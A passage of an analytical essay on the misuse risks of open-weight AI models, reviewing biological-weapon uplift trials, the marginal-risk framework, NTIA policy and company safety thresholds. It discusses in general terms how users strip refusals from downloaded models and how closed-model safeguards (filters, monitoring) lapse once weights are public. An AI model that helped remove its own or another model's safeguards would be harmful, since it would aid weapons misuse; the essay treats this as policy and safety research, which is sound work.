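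The study was also limited as evidence in the debate over open weights because both models still had their safeguards, and Mouton and colleagues did not test altered models. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web.

### OpenAI's trial

OpenAI came closer to testing a model without refusals by giving its experts a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students used the standard version. Each participant worked through five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers against rubrics that biosecurity specialists had prepared.

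Accuracy and completeness both improved with GPT-4, and the experts gained more than the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though some of that may only reflect language models' tendency to write long answers. OpenAI found no evidence that the model saved time. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level OpenAI considered worrying. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

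Whether the results were statistically significant depended on the standard OpenAI chose. A researcher who makes 20 comparisons at the usual 5 percent standard should expect about one false positive even if there is no real effect. OpenAI made many comparisons, so it applied a stricter standard to each. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. The stricter standard is defensible if any of the measures could have become the main finding, and the looser one is defensible if total accuracy was the main question from the start.

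OpenAI warned against relying on statistical significance here. The usual standards protect scientists from reporting effects that do not exist, but in a test meant to give early warning of a dangerous model, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm. That is a good reason not to treat the result as evidence that the model is safe, but it does not make the result evidence of danger. OpenAI also admitted that it did not know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

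Experts may have gained more because they asked better questions or because their model did not refuse. OpenAI gave the unrestricted version only to experts, so its trial cannot separate the two explanations. The difference matters for open-weight models because users can remove their refusals. Doing so would do little for novices if expertise explains the gap, but if refusals explain it, an altered model might help novices more than the students' small gain suggests.

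None of the four studies compared people who had an altered open-weight model with people who had only the internet. Gopal and colleagues tested an altered open-weight model but had no control group, while Mouton and colleagues had a control group but left the model's safeguards on. OpenAI's results for experts are the closest substitute. They suggest that the open models of 2023 added little beyond the internet, because Llama 2 was much weaker than GPT-4. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen once people could download a model as capable as GPT-4.

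### Plans on paper and work in a laboratory

All four studies measured what people could find out or write down. No participant had to grow, build or test anything, and a person can answer a written question correctly without being able to carry out the procedure. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) criticized RAND's summary for saying that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, when RAND had studied only the writing of plans. Walsh thought OpenAI might have overstated its conclusion too.

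Physical work is probably the harder part of making a biological weapon. OpenAI found more dangerous material on the ordinary internet than it had expected. Because bioterrorism is rare, it inferred that attackers were more likely held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise. Mouton and colleagues cite a terrorism database in which 36 of 209,706 attacks over 50 years used biological weapons, and the median number of deaths in those 36 was zero. This record shows how difficult such attacks were before language models, but we can't infer from it how many people would try, or succeed, if the task became easier.

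A paper trial overstates the danger if participants learn things they could never put into practice, and understates it if a model is most useful later, in the laboratory, when an experiment fails and a beginner does not know why. The author who defended the MIT study expected models to be most useful in the laboratory. The author's most important questions as a newcomer there had been ones for a senior graduate student, and a language model could probably answer them.

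A reader objected that such questions sound innocent, so closed models answer them too, and withholding weights would not stop anyone from asking. The objection is strong, although the provider of a closed model might notice a worrying pattern in a series of these questions. Only laboratory trials could settle how much this kind of tutoring helps, and no one had published any by early 2024.

### What the two sides concluded

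Critics of open release warned about the next generation of models. The policy paper that 1a3orn had attacked said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which sharing them does more harm than good, but that future models would. They did not say how to recognize such a model, and instead proposed making developers who release weights, or fail to secure them, liable for any catastrophe above a set level of deaths or damage, and requiring insurance against it. Insurers would then have to judge how dangerous each model was.

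In a 2023 statement quoted in *Propaganda or Science*, Anthropic judged that models without safeguards probably helped a malicious person only slightly more than the internet did, but worried that serious risks might arrive within two to three years. It had not published the data behind that judgment. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that even if GPT-4 was not quite good enough to make an expert dangerous, no one could assume the same of GPT-5. Christopher Mouton, RAND's lead author, agreed that future models might close the gap, DailyAI reported.

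Later evidence gave the critics some support. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached the opposite conclusion from their RAND colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports large gains for novices on tasks done at a computer.

Defenders of open release pointed out that nobody had measured a clear uplift. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took OpenAI's trial to show "negligible additional risk", though the trial was too small to support that conclusion. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still found that the evidence did not support the popular fears.

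These conclusions are compatible, since a harmless model in 2023 can have a dangerous successor in 2026. The two sides disagreed more about what to do in the meantime. In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, one self-described supporter of open source called the claim that AI is no use for making biological weapons "ultimately a losing argument", because AI was becoming useful for so many other things. Another participant said that much of the other side's worry came from not knowing which future models safety advocates would ever allow anyone to release. A third would have worried much less about limits that loosened when tests showed a class of models to be safe, but expected regulators only to tighten them.

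## 2023 to 2024: Marginal risk becomes the test

The argument about control groups in biology soon spread to other kinds of misuse. If researchers must compare a chatbot with a search engine before calling it a biological danger, it seems fair to expect a similar comparison before they call it a danger to bank accounts or computer networks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) made this a general requirement. It defined marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search.

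The paper appeared in February 2024, while the US government was studying the same question. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Department of Commerce to report on open weights, and its agency NTIA had just requested public comments. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, including Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, who had argued in December that safety training was pointless against determined attackers. A few worked for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or host open models and so had an interest in the answer.

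### Five properties and six steps

Kapoor and colleagues listed five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones:

- More people can get them.
- Users can customize them more thoroughly.
- Users can adapt and run them on their own machines.
- Developers cannot withdraw them.
- Developers cannot easily monitor or moderate what people do with them.

Most of these properties have both good and bad effects. Running a model locally lets a hospital use it without sending patients' records to another company, but it also lets a swindler use it without anyone reading his prompts. Customization has produced a better language model for Thai speakers, and people can also use it to remove refusals. Kapoor and colleagues argued that openness lets more people decide what a model may say, speeds up innovation and science, makes models easier to inspect and reduces market concentration.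 They qualified several of these claims, noting for example that researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace the sources of a model's biases, and that open weights will not reduce a few companies' dominance of the chip market.

To assess the risks, they adapted a method from computer security called threat modeling. It has six steps:

1. **Threat:** Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
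2. **Existing risk:** Establish how much of this harm occurs without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defenses:** Describe what already protects people, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Marginal risk:** Give evidence of what open-weight models add to the existing risk, in spite of those defenses.
5. **Ease of defense:** Work out how far people could adapt, including by using AI themselves.
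6. **Uncertainty:** State the assumptions that the analysis depends on.

Critics had often gone straight from identifying a threat to opposing open release. The steps about existing risk and defenses make that harder. A language model may write an excellent fraudulent email, but the email still has to get past the same filters as one written by a person. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned in 2020 against applying the habits of computer security to all of AI. Their warning applies less here because the steps require an analyst to ask whether a defense exists, which is where software and biology differ most.

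Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only one completed all six steps. Four offered no evidence of marginal risk, and two offered some. The MIT exercise with an altered Llama 2 identified its threat clearly and covered some existing defenses, but it got no credit for the other four steps. A study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but it left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which is probably much larger.

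The complete study concerned AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1 percent of those on forums that share such material, traced most of the computer-generated images to the open Stable Diffusion models, and examined the available defenses.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed only seven studies, which they chose themselves and graded against a standard of their own that the studies had not set out to meet. They also stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily mistaken. The survey supports the claim that hardly anyone had demonstrated a marginal risk by early 2024, but it does not show that the risk was low.

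### Hacking and sexual imagery

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases themselves: the use of AI to find flaws in software, and its use to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual images without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups who target acquaintances or public figures |
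| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot had made over 100,000 sexualized images of women |
| Existing defenses | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same automated tools | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| Marginal risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open-weight models | Vast numbers of images; users can tune a model to depict a particular person |
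| Ease of defense | Good; defenders can use AI too and have better access to their own systems | Poor; the models run on a phone or laptop, though sites can remove specially tuned versions |
| Uncertainty | Assumes that defenders invest and that the offense-defense balance holds as models improve | Even if future models are safer, people will go on misusing the old ones |
| Verdict | Low at present | Considerable at present |

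The models in both columns share the same five properties, so openness alone cannot explain the different verdicts. They differ partly because a closed service can block some kinds of misuse more easily than others. A provider can refuse to undress someone in a photograph because hardly anyone has a good reason to ask. It can't easily refuse to look for flaws in code, because programmers ask for that every day and an attacker's request looks the same. Keeping the weights private thus prevents more misuse of image generators than of models that check code. Defenders can also use a model that finds flaws to repair their own software, whereas the victim of a fake image gains nothing from having the image generator.

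AI-generated images were already causing harm. Kapoor and colleagues cited several incidents involving open models, including one in which fake nude pictures of teenage girls circulated in a Spanish town. But the most publicized case, the fake images of the singer Taylor Swift in early 2024, came from a closed model, as NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) pointed out.

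The conclusion about hacking was more provisional, because it assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It described the models of early 2024. By 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put a leading Chinese open-weight model only a few months behind closed models on hacking tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues did not recommend withholding models even when the marginal risk was high. They considered it infeasible to stop the spread of image generators because so many computers already had them, and favored action against the images and the specially tuned models instead. They said their framework cannot be used to decide whether to release a model, since it provides no way to weigh the risks against the benefits or against the downsides of not releasing it. They also set aside unforeseen dangers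 and scenarios in which AI takes over.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is a difference between two situations:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk in the baseline situation.

The marginal risk of a new open-weight model depends on the baseline. As an invented example, suppose a crime would have 100 victims a year if criminals had only web search, 130 if they also had closed models, 150 with existing open-weight models added, and 155 if the new model were released.

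| Baseline | Victims in the baseline | Added by the time of the new release | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 100 | 55 | The effect of all language models together |
| Closed models | 130 | 25 | The effect of all open-weight models |
| Open-weight models already released | 150 | 5 | The effect of this one release |

All three differences are correct, so two people who both say "marginal risk" can correctly report 55 and 5. For a developer deciding whether to release this model, the relevant number is 5, because withholding it would spare only those 5 victims. A government writing a rule for all developers has to add up the effects of every release the rule would prevent, and the total could be much larger. Shevlane and Dafoe had recommended that researchers think in this second way.

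The marginal risk of sexual images can vary widely with the baseline. Open image generators have done a great deal of harm compared with Photoshop, but another one of similar quality adds very little to the harm from those that anyone can already download.

Kapoor and colleagues allowed for various baselines, including hypothetical ones, but insisted that analysts describe them realistically. A comparison between an open-weight model and a closed service should count the service's actual failures, including jailbreaks and misuse of fine-tuning. Counting these failures raises the baseline risk and so lowers the marginal risk of open weights.

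The baseline is harder to define when it includes models that have not been released yet. A company may argue that its own model adds only a few months of risk because a competitor will soon release something similar. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if every company counts its competitors' expected models, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to. Where AI worsens an existing danger, the paper usually recommends measuring marginal rather than total risk, but with the increase given in absolute numbers, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

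### The US government decides to watch

NTIA had to advise the president on the risks and benefits of open-weight models and on how the government should respond. The most contentious question was whether, and when, the government should restrict the models' release. The agency received 332 comments, held two public events and published its report on July 30, 2024. Commenters generally agreed that NTIA should look at marginal risks and benefits.

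NTIA applied a strict version of the test, counting a risk from open-weight models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from each of closed models, other technologies, and open-weight models already released. In the invented example, only the harm to the last five victims would count. NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe models did not make it wise to release another.

The agency had found no uplift for biological weapons and considered the marginal risk in hacking unclear. Criminals already had free tools and might not bother to learn new ones, and in the near term open models would probably help them most with deceptive messages. The agency also noted that security companies build defensive tools on open weights, partly because they can then analyze sensitive data without sending it to anyone else.

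NTIA concluded more firmly that open models had increased the risk of sexual images of children and of people who had not consented, beyond the risk from closed models and older technology. Open models let people produce so many of these images that moderators and police could not keep up. But the report's scope mostly excluded such image generators, because the executive order defined the models in question as having at least tens of billions of weights. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people had used to make abuse images, has 860 million. A restriction based on that definition would therefore not have covered the models behind the clearest marginal harm.

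NTIA compared three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. Restrictions might keep dangerous tools from terrorists and hostile states. They might also slow safety research, push developers abroad and achieve little if other countries kept releasing models. Some commenters thought restrictions would violate constitutional free speech rights. Accepting or promoting openness without monitoring would leave the government unable to anticipate dangers. NTIA recommended monitoring because the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. When it announced the report, it sounded more decided, presenting its advice as support for making powerful models widely available.

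NTIA proposed monitoring in three stages. The government would first collect evidence through research and audits, including audits of closed models, whose abilities tend to appear in open-weight models later. It would then compare the evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. If a model crossed a threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, officials could restrict access or take other measures. NTIA also wanted officials to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

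This was close to a policy of capability thresholds, although NTIA left most of the work of setting them to others. The agency acknowledged two weaknesses in the plan. The government could not yet monitor many of these risks, and unless research improved, evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after somebody had released the dangerous model. The plan depends on officials having enough time to test a closed model, agree that it is dangerous and act before an open-weight equivalent appears. A few months would be very little time for that. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that the executive order that had commissioned the report was rescinded on January 20, 2025.

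The marginal-risk test outlasted the order. That same month, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk.

### Ten small increases

Suppose that developers release ten models one after another, and that each raises the risk of some crime by 3 percent over the level its predecessor left. These figures are invented too. The total increase is

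1.03¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.34,

or about 34 percent. If the rule is that no release may add more than 5 percent to the existing risk, all ten pass. Measured from the original starting point, the second release already brings the increase to about 6 percent and fails.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish between measuring marginal risk against a baseline without modern AI and against one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent about which they used. With the second baseline, each new model can look acceptable while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

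By October 2025 this worry applied to actual company policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's thresholds, for example, depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so, read literally, a second model with the same dangerous ability would not meet them. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it judged that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing ones, a standard that Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* called a "moving target".

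Williams and colleagues remark that no airline could persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison works well for accidents, which increase with the number of users. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse, since an attacker who already has a capable model without safeguards may gain nothing from another. But a second model can still add risk, because two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

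Defenders of the marginal test can answer that the problem is the moving baseline, not the comparison itself. Kapoor and colleagues' own examples of baselines include web search, which does not become more dangerous with every new model. Ten releases that each add no risk also add none in total. Williams and colleagues still call marginal risk a sensible approach in general, and Alaga and Chen want developers to say which baseline they use and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

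These answers seem right to me as arithmetic but incomplete as policy.

Measured against a fixed baseline, the total has risen by 34 percent. No single developer caused that rise, and the developer of the eleventh model can still prevent only its own 3 percent, so limiting the total requires a rule that covers all developers. The increases also have to be large enough to measure, and a rise of 3 percent would almost certainly not be statistically significant in a study as small as RAND's.

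### Weak studies and the burden of proof

That leads to a second objection, that a lack of evidence may reflect a lack of good studies. In their summary of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues contrasted the alarming MIT exercise, which could not establish danger without a control group, with the trials by RAND and OpenAI. Those trials had too few participants to rule out a moderate effect, so they do not show that the models are safe.

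Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that evidence of minimal marginal risk today is not conclusive evidence about the future and calling for more research. That answers critics who worry about the next generation of models, but not those who doubt the measurements of the current one. The research has been slow. In November 2026, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

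When the evidence is poor, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. The six steps do not settle this, but the accompanying recommendations lean toward release. Kapoor and colleagues wanted policymakers to consider further intervention if research showed a significant marginal risk, and to impose heavy burdens on open developers only with sufficient justification. NTIA likewise said that restrictions on access should require "significant evidence of risk". Raman and colleagues instead preferred to err on the side of safety when data are limited, and recommended an "affirmative safety" approach, under which developers must show that their models are safe.

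The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that release is permanent, whereas a developer who waits can still release the model later. NTIA replied that waiting has drawbacks too, because a ban would deprive researchers of the models they need to gather the missing evidence. Kapoor and colleagues added that developers could not meet some of the proposed duties, because they cannot supervise how other people use an open-weight model.

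The reply is more persuasive for some harms than for others. A government can watch spam and fraud, learn and respond, so it makes sense to require evidence before restricting a model. But the first clear evidence of a pathogen might be an epidemic, so it is reasonable to ask more of the developer in that case. Developers can test what a model can do before release, although nobody can prove that a release will never contribute to a disaster. Governments and companies still had not agreed on where to draw that line two years later, when *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

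## 2025 to 2026: Stronger biology results and the first thresholds crossed

Some AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that name dangerous abilities in advance and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied the higher biological safeguards in their frameworks for the first time, both to closed models. Each company acted because it could no longer rule out that its model had crossed the threshold, though it had not confirmed this.

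### Thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless protections keep the risk acceptable. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying one. The deployment standard then requires safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the security standard requires Anthropic to protect the weights from theft by most attackers. Anthropic believed its models were far below a further threshold, which concerns help to state weapons programs.

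OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar threshold, called "High". According to the technology site BGR, a model reaches it if it gives novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. In June 2025, OpenAI still placed o3, one of its most advanced models, below that threshold.

No test directly measures whether a model's help is "significant" or "meaningful", so developers rely on proxies. If a model does badly on Anthropic's easier tests, Anthropic can conclude that it is safely below the threshold. To show that a model is above the threshold, Anthropic needs harder and slower tests, usually with human volunteers. Both models of 2025 did too well on the easier tests to be ruled out, but nobody had shown on the harder ones that they were dangerous.

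### Why Anthropic could not clear Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran an uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent and people with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, each give or take 13 points. People with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average by the control group's to get an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

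Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The margins of error justify that caution, because the uplift would be above 5 if the control group's true average were 12 percent, the bottom of its range, and about 1.7 if it were 38 percent, the top.

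No model, however dangerous, could have reached the fivefold threshold in this trial either. The control group scored 25 percent and nobody can score more than 100 percent, so the highest possible uplift was fourfold. The trial could only have cleared a model or left it in doubt. Anthropic also gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was impossible to reach too, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

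The other evidence was mixed. Working alone on two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83 on one, just above Anthropic's 0.8 threshold for ruling a model in, and 0.72 on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than older Claude models and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Every participant in the planning trial, with or without a model, made critical errors. Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections and might switch them off if it found the model didn't need them.

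Anthropic measures success against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Keeping that baseline fixed prevents several small increases from going unnoticed because each new model is compared only with the last.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

OpenAI gave the same problem as a reason for its own decision two months later. ChatGPT agent, released on July 17, 2025, could browse the web and operate software for its user, and it was the first product that OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several minor improvements could together push a model over it.

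OpenAI's evidence included test scores and ratings from seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists, who each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated its success at their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from other fields most, because those people already had the laboratory experience and judgment that an undergraduate would still need. The specialists also found errors that could lead a moderately experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

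On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median score of 42 percent among 19 scientists with doctorates. On an unpublished multiple-choice test of practical know-how, it scored above 63 percent, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile. As with Opus 4, the same document contains results that could support either conclusion.

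OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, again as a precaution. Google DeepMind also released models with heightened biological safeguards, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of that year's *International AI Safety Report*.

### Tests and plans at a computer

The most widely quoted evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop. It consists of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model in the original study answered 43.8 percent correctly, compared with 22.1 percent for virologists answering within their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of the experts, according to METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

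The model is ahead of the specialists, but the scoring may exaggerate its lead. Each question has several statements, and in the strict version a correct answer must select all the true ones and no others. Suppose a question has five statements and mistakes are independent. Someone who judges 74 percent of statements correctly gets the whole question right about 22 percent of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), while someone who judges 85 percent correctly does so about 44 percent of the time. A lead of 11 points on single statements would therefore be enough to double the score.

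A model's score also doesn't show how much the model helps a novice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested this on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people without scientific or technical backgrounds worked on the written questions over two months, and 47 people who could program worked on the coding tasks, usually one each. Novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they outperformed experts. But they did worse than the models alone, so they missed some answers that the models got right by themselves.

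Gains in answering questions have not carried over reliably to planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, of an unreleased model. Participants in the biological scenarios had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. Some planned an attack with a search engine, some with the model, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The model's instructions sometimes matched those of an expert teacher, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons.

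The Amazon team counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. Anthropic had handled uncertainty the opposite way, keeping the safeguards on because its result was too imprecise to clear the model. The same small, noisy study could therefore lead to more caution under Anthropic's rule but leave the threshold uncrossed under the Amazon team's.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

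*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that the debate had lacked since 2023. The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or were short.

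Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no protocols or instruction in laboratory methods. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was how many people completed the three core tasks.

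| Outcome | With a model | Internet only | Ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| The cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| A typical task, estimated afterward from all the data | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The result for the core tasks is weak evidence in either direction. So few people finished that the data are consistent both with model access cutting the success rate by three quarters and with it multiplying the rate by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at the rates they observed.

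The pooled estimate for a typical task uses more of the data and suggests a modest benefit. People with a model were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues made the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered result, but the two do not conflict.

The trial provides better evidence against a very large effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 percent without a model and 27 percent with one, and METR says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Mid-2025 models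 probably gave novices much less help than that.

### Why the gains shrink in the laboratory

A specialist who writes a test question supplies the relevant facts in the right vocabulary, and the question has a known answer. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which facts matter, what to ask next or whether the reply is wrong. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of people with a model never gave it an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, makes the related criticism that existing tests use charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

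Long procedures also hide gains on single steps. Suppose novices succeed at the first step of a two-step job 50 percent of the time and at the second 10 percent of the time, so about 5 percent complete both. If a model raises success on the first step to 80 percent and doesn't change the second, 8 percent complete both. In a group of 77, that means about six people instead of four, a difference no trial of that size could distinguish from luck.

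*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* found in November 2026 that bad advice was partly to blame for the result, which many people had taken to mean that a model can't teach hands-on skill. For the paper, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with choosing materials, a step people could do entirely at a computer. According to the original records, 56 people with a model had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21 percent) finished the task. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and among them the success rate of the manual work was as high as 41 percent.

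That figure is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. Still, it changes what to expect from the next trial, because better answers would help little if models had failed only at teaching manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a repeat of the trial could well show a larger uplift.

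*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by SecureBio researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also disputes how much protection inexperience offers. It estimates that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, although diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports this view, since more than half the people without a model succeeded at cell culture, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But about 94 percent of participants had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks, even with a laboratory, equipment and materials provided.

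For a novice acting alone, the laboratory trial is a better guide to a real attack than a question-and-answer test, because an attacker has to make something. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to join the steps into one continuous project. On the other hand, an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with others and use a newer model.

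The question tests are more informative about people who already have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe had argued that publication is most dangerous when it reaches people like this, who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. OpenAI's seven specialists also expected them to gain most from ChatGPT agent. The laboratory trial excluded them. METR wants trials with experts to start soon but expects them to be much harder to run. Knowledge may also matter more as machines take over manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn written requests into experiments, though its builders did not test whether novices could do anything dangerous with it.

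### Safeguards that depend on a closed model

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to their uncertainty in much the same way. Both use automatic filters to check what users ask and what the model answers, monitor conversations, pay outsiders to report jailbreaks, and relax the restrictions for vetted users. Nearly all of these measures depend on the model staying on the developer's machines.

| Safeguard on the closed model | After anyone can download the weights |
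|---|---|
| Safety training | Comes with the download, but users can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Work only if the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring, bans and reports to the police | The developer sees no conversations and has no accounts to close |
| Exemptions for vetted users | Everybody has full access |
| Repairs after a new jailbreak | Reach only people who install them |
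| Protection of the weights from theft | Has nothing left to protect |

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent's safety training produced a safe answer 87.9 percent of the time on difficult prompts from biologists who were trying to defeat it. For the rest, OpenAI relied on safeguards outside the model, which would not be included if the model were released for download. OpenAI also expected an attacker to need the model for weeks or months, and Anthropic thought most of the risk came from long processes with repeated questions. Such prolonged use would give monitoring time to work.

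A developer following Anthropic's framework could not openly release a model above the threshold, because the security standard is meant to keep criminals from getting the model's weights, which an open release would give to everyone. But the framework binds only Anthropic, so an open-weight developer can set a different threshold or have none.

Developers cannot undo an open release, which also affects how they can test. METR proposes large laboratory trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. If a trial shows that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, the developer can add them, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. METR notes that this reasoning fails for releases that nobody can roll back. An open-weight developer would need the trial's results before release. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and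 Hong and colleagues published it almost six months after the last session. By then, an open-weight model of similar ability might already be available.

Supporters of open release can reasonably cite the trial itself in reply. Participants who used leading closed models with the safety filters switched off had help fairly close to what an open-weight model of the same ability would give, yet they completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. If the models of mid-2025 helped novices so little, releasing open-weight models of equal ability in 2026 would have added little risk from novices. This argument does not cover people with laboratory experience or the better models that have appeared since.

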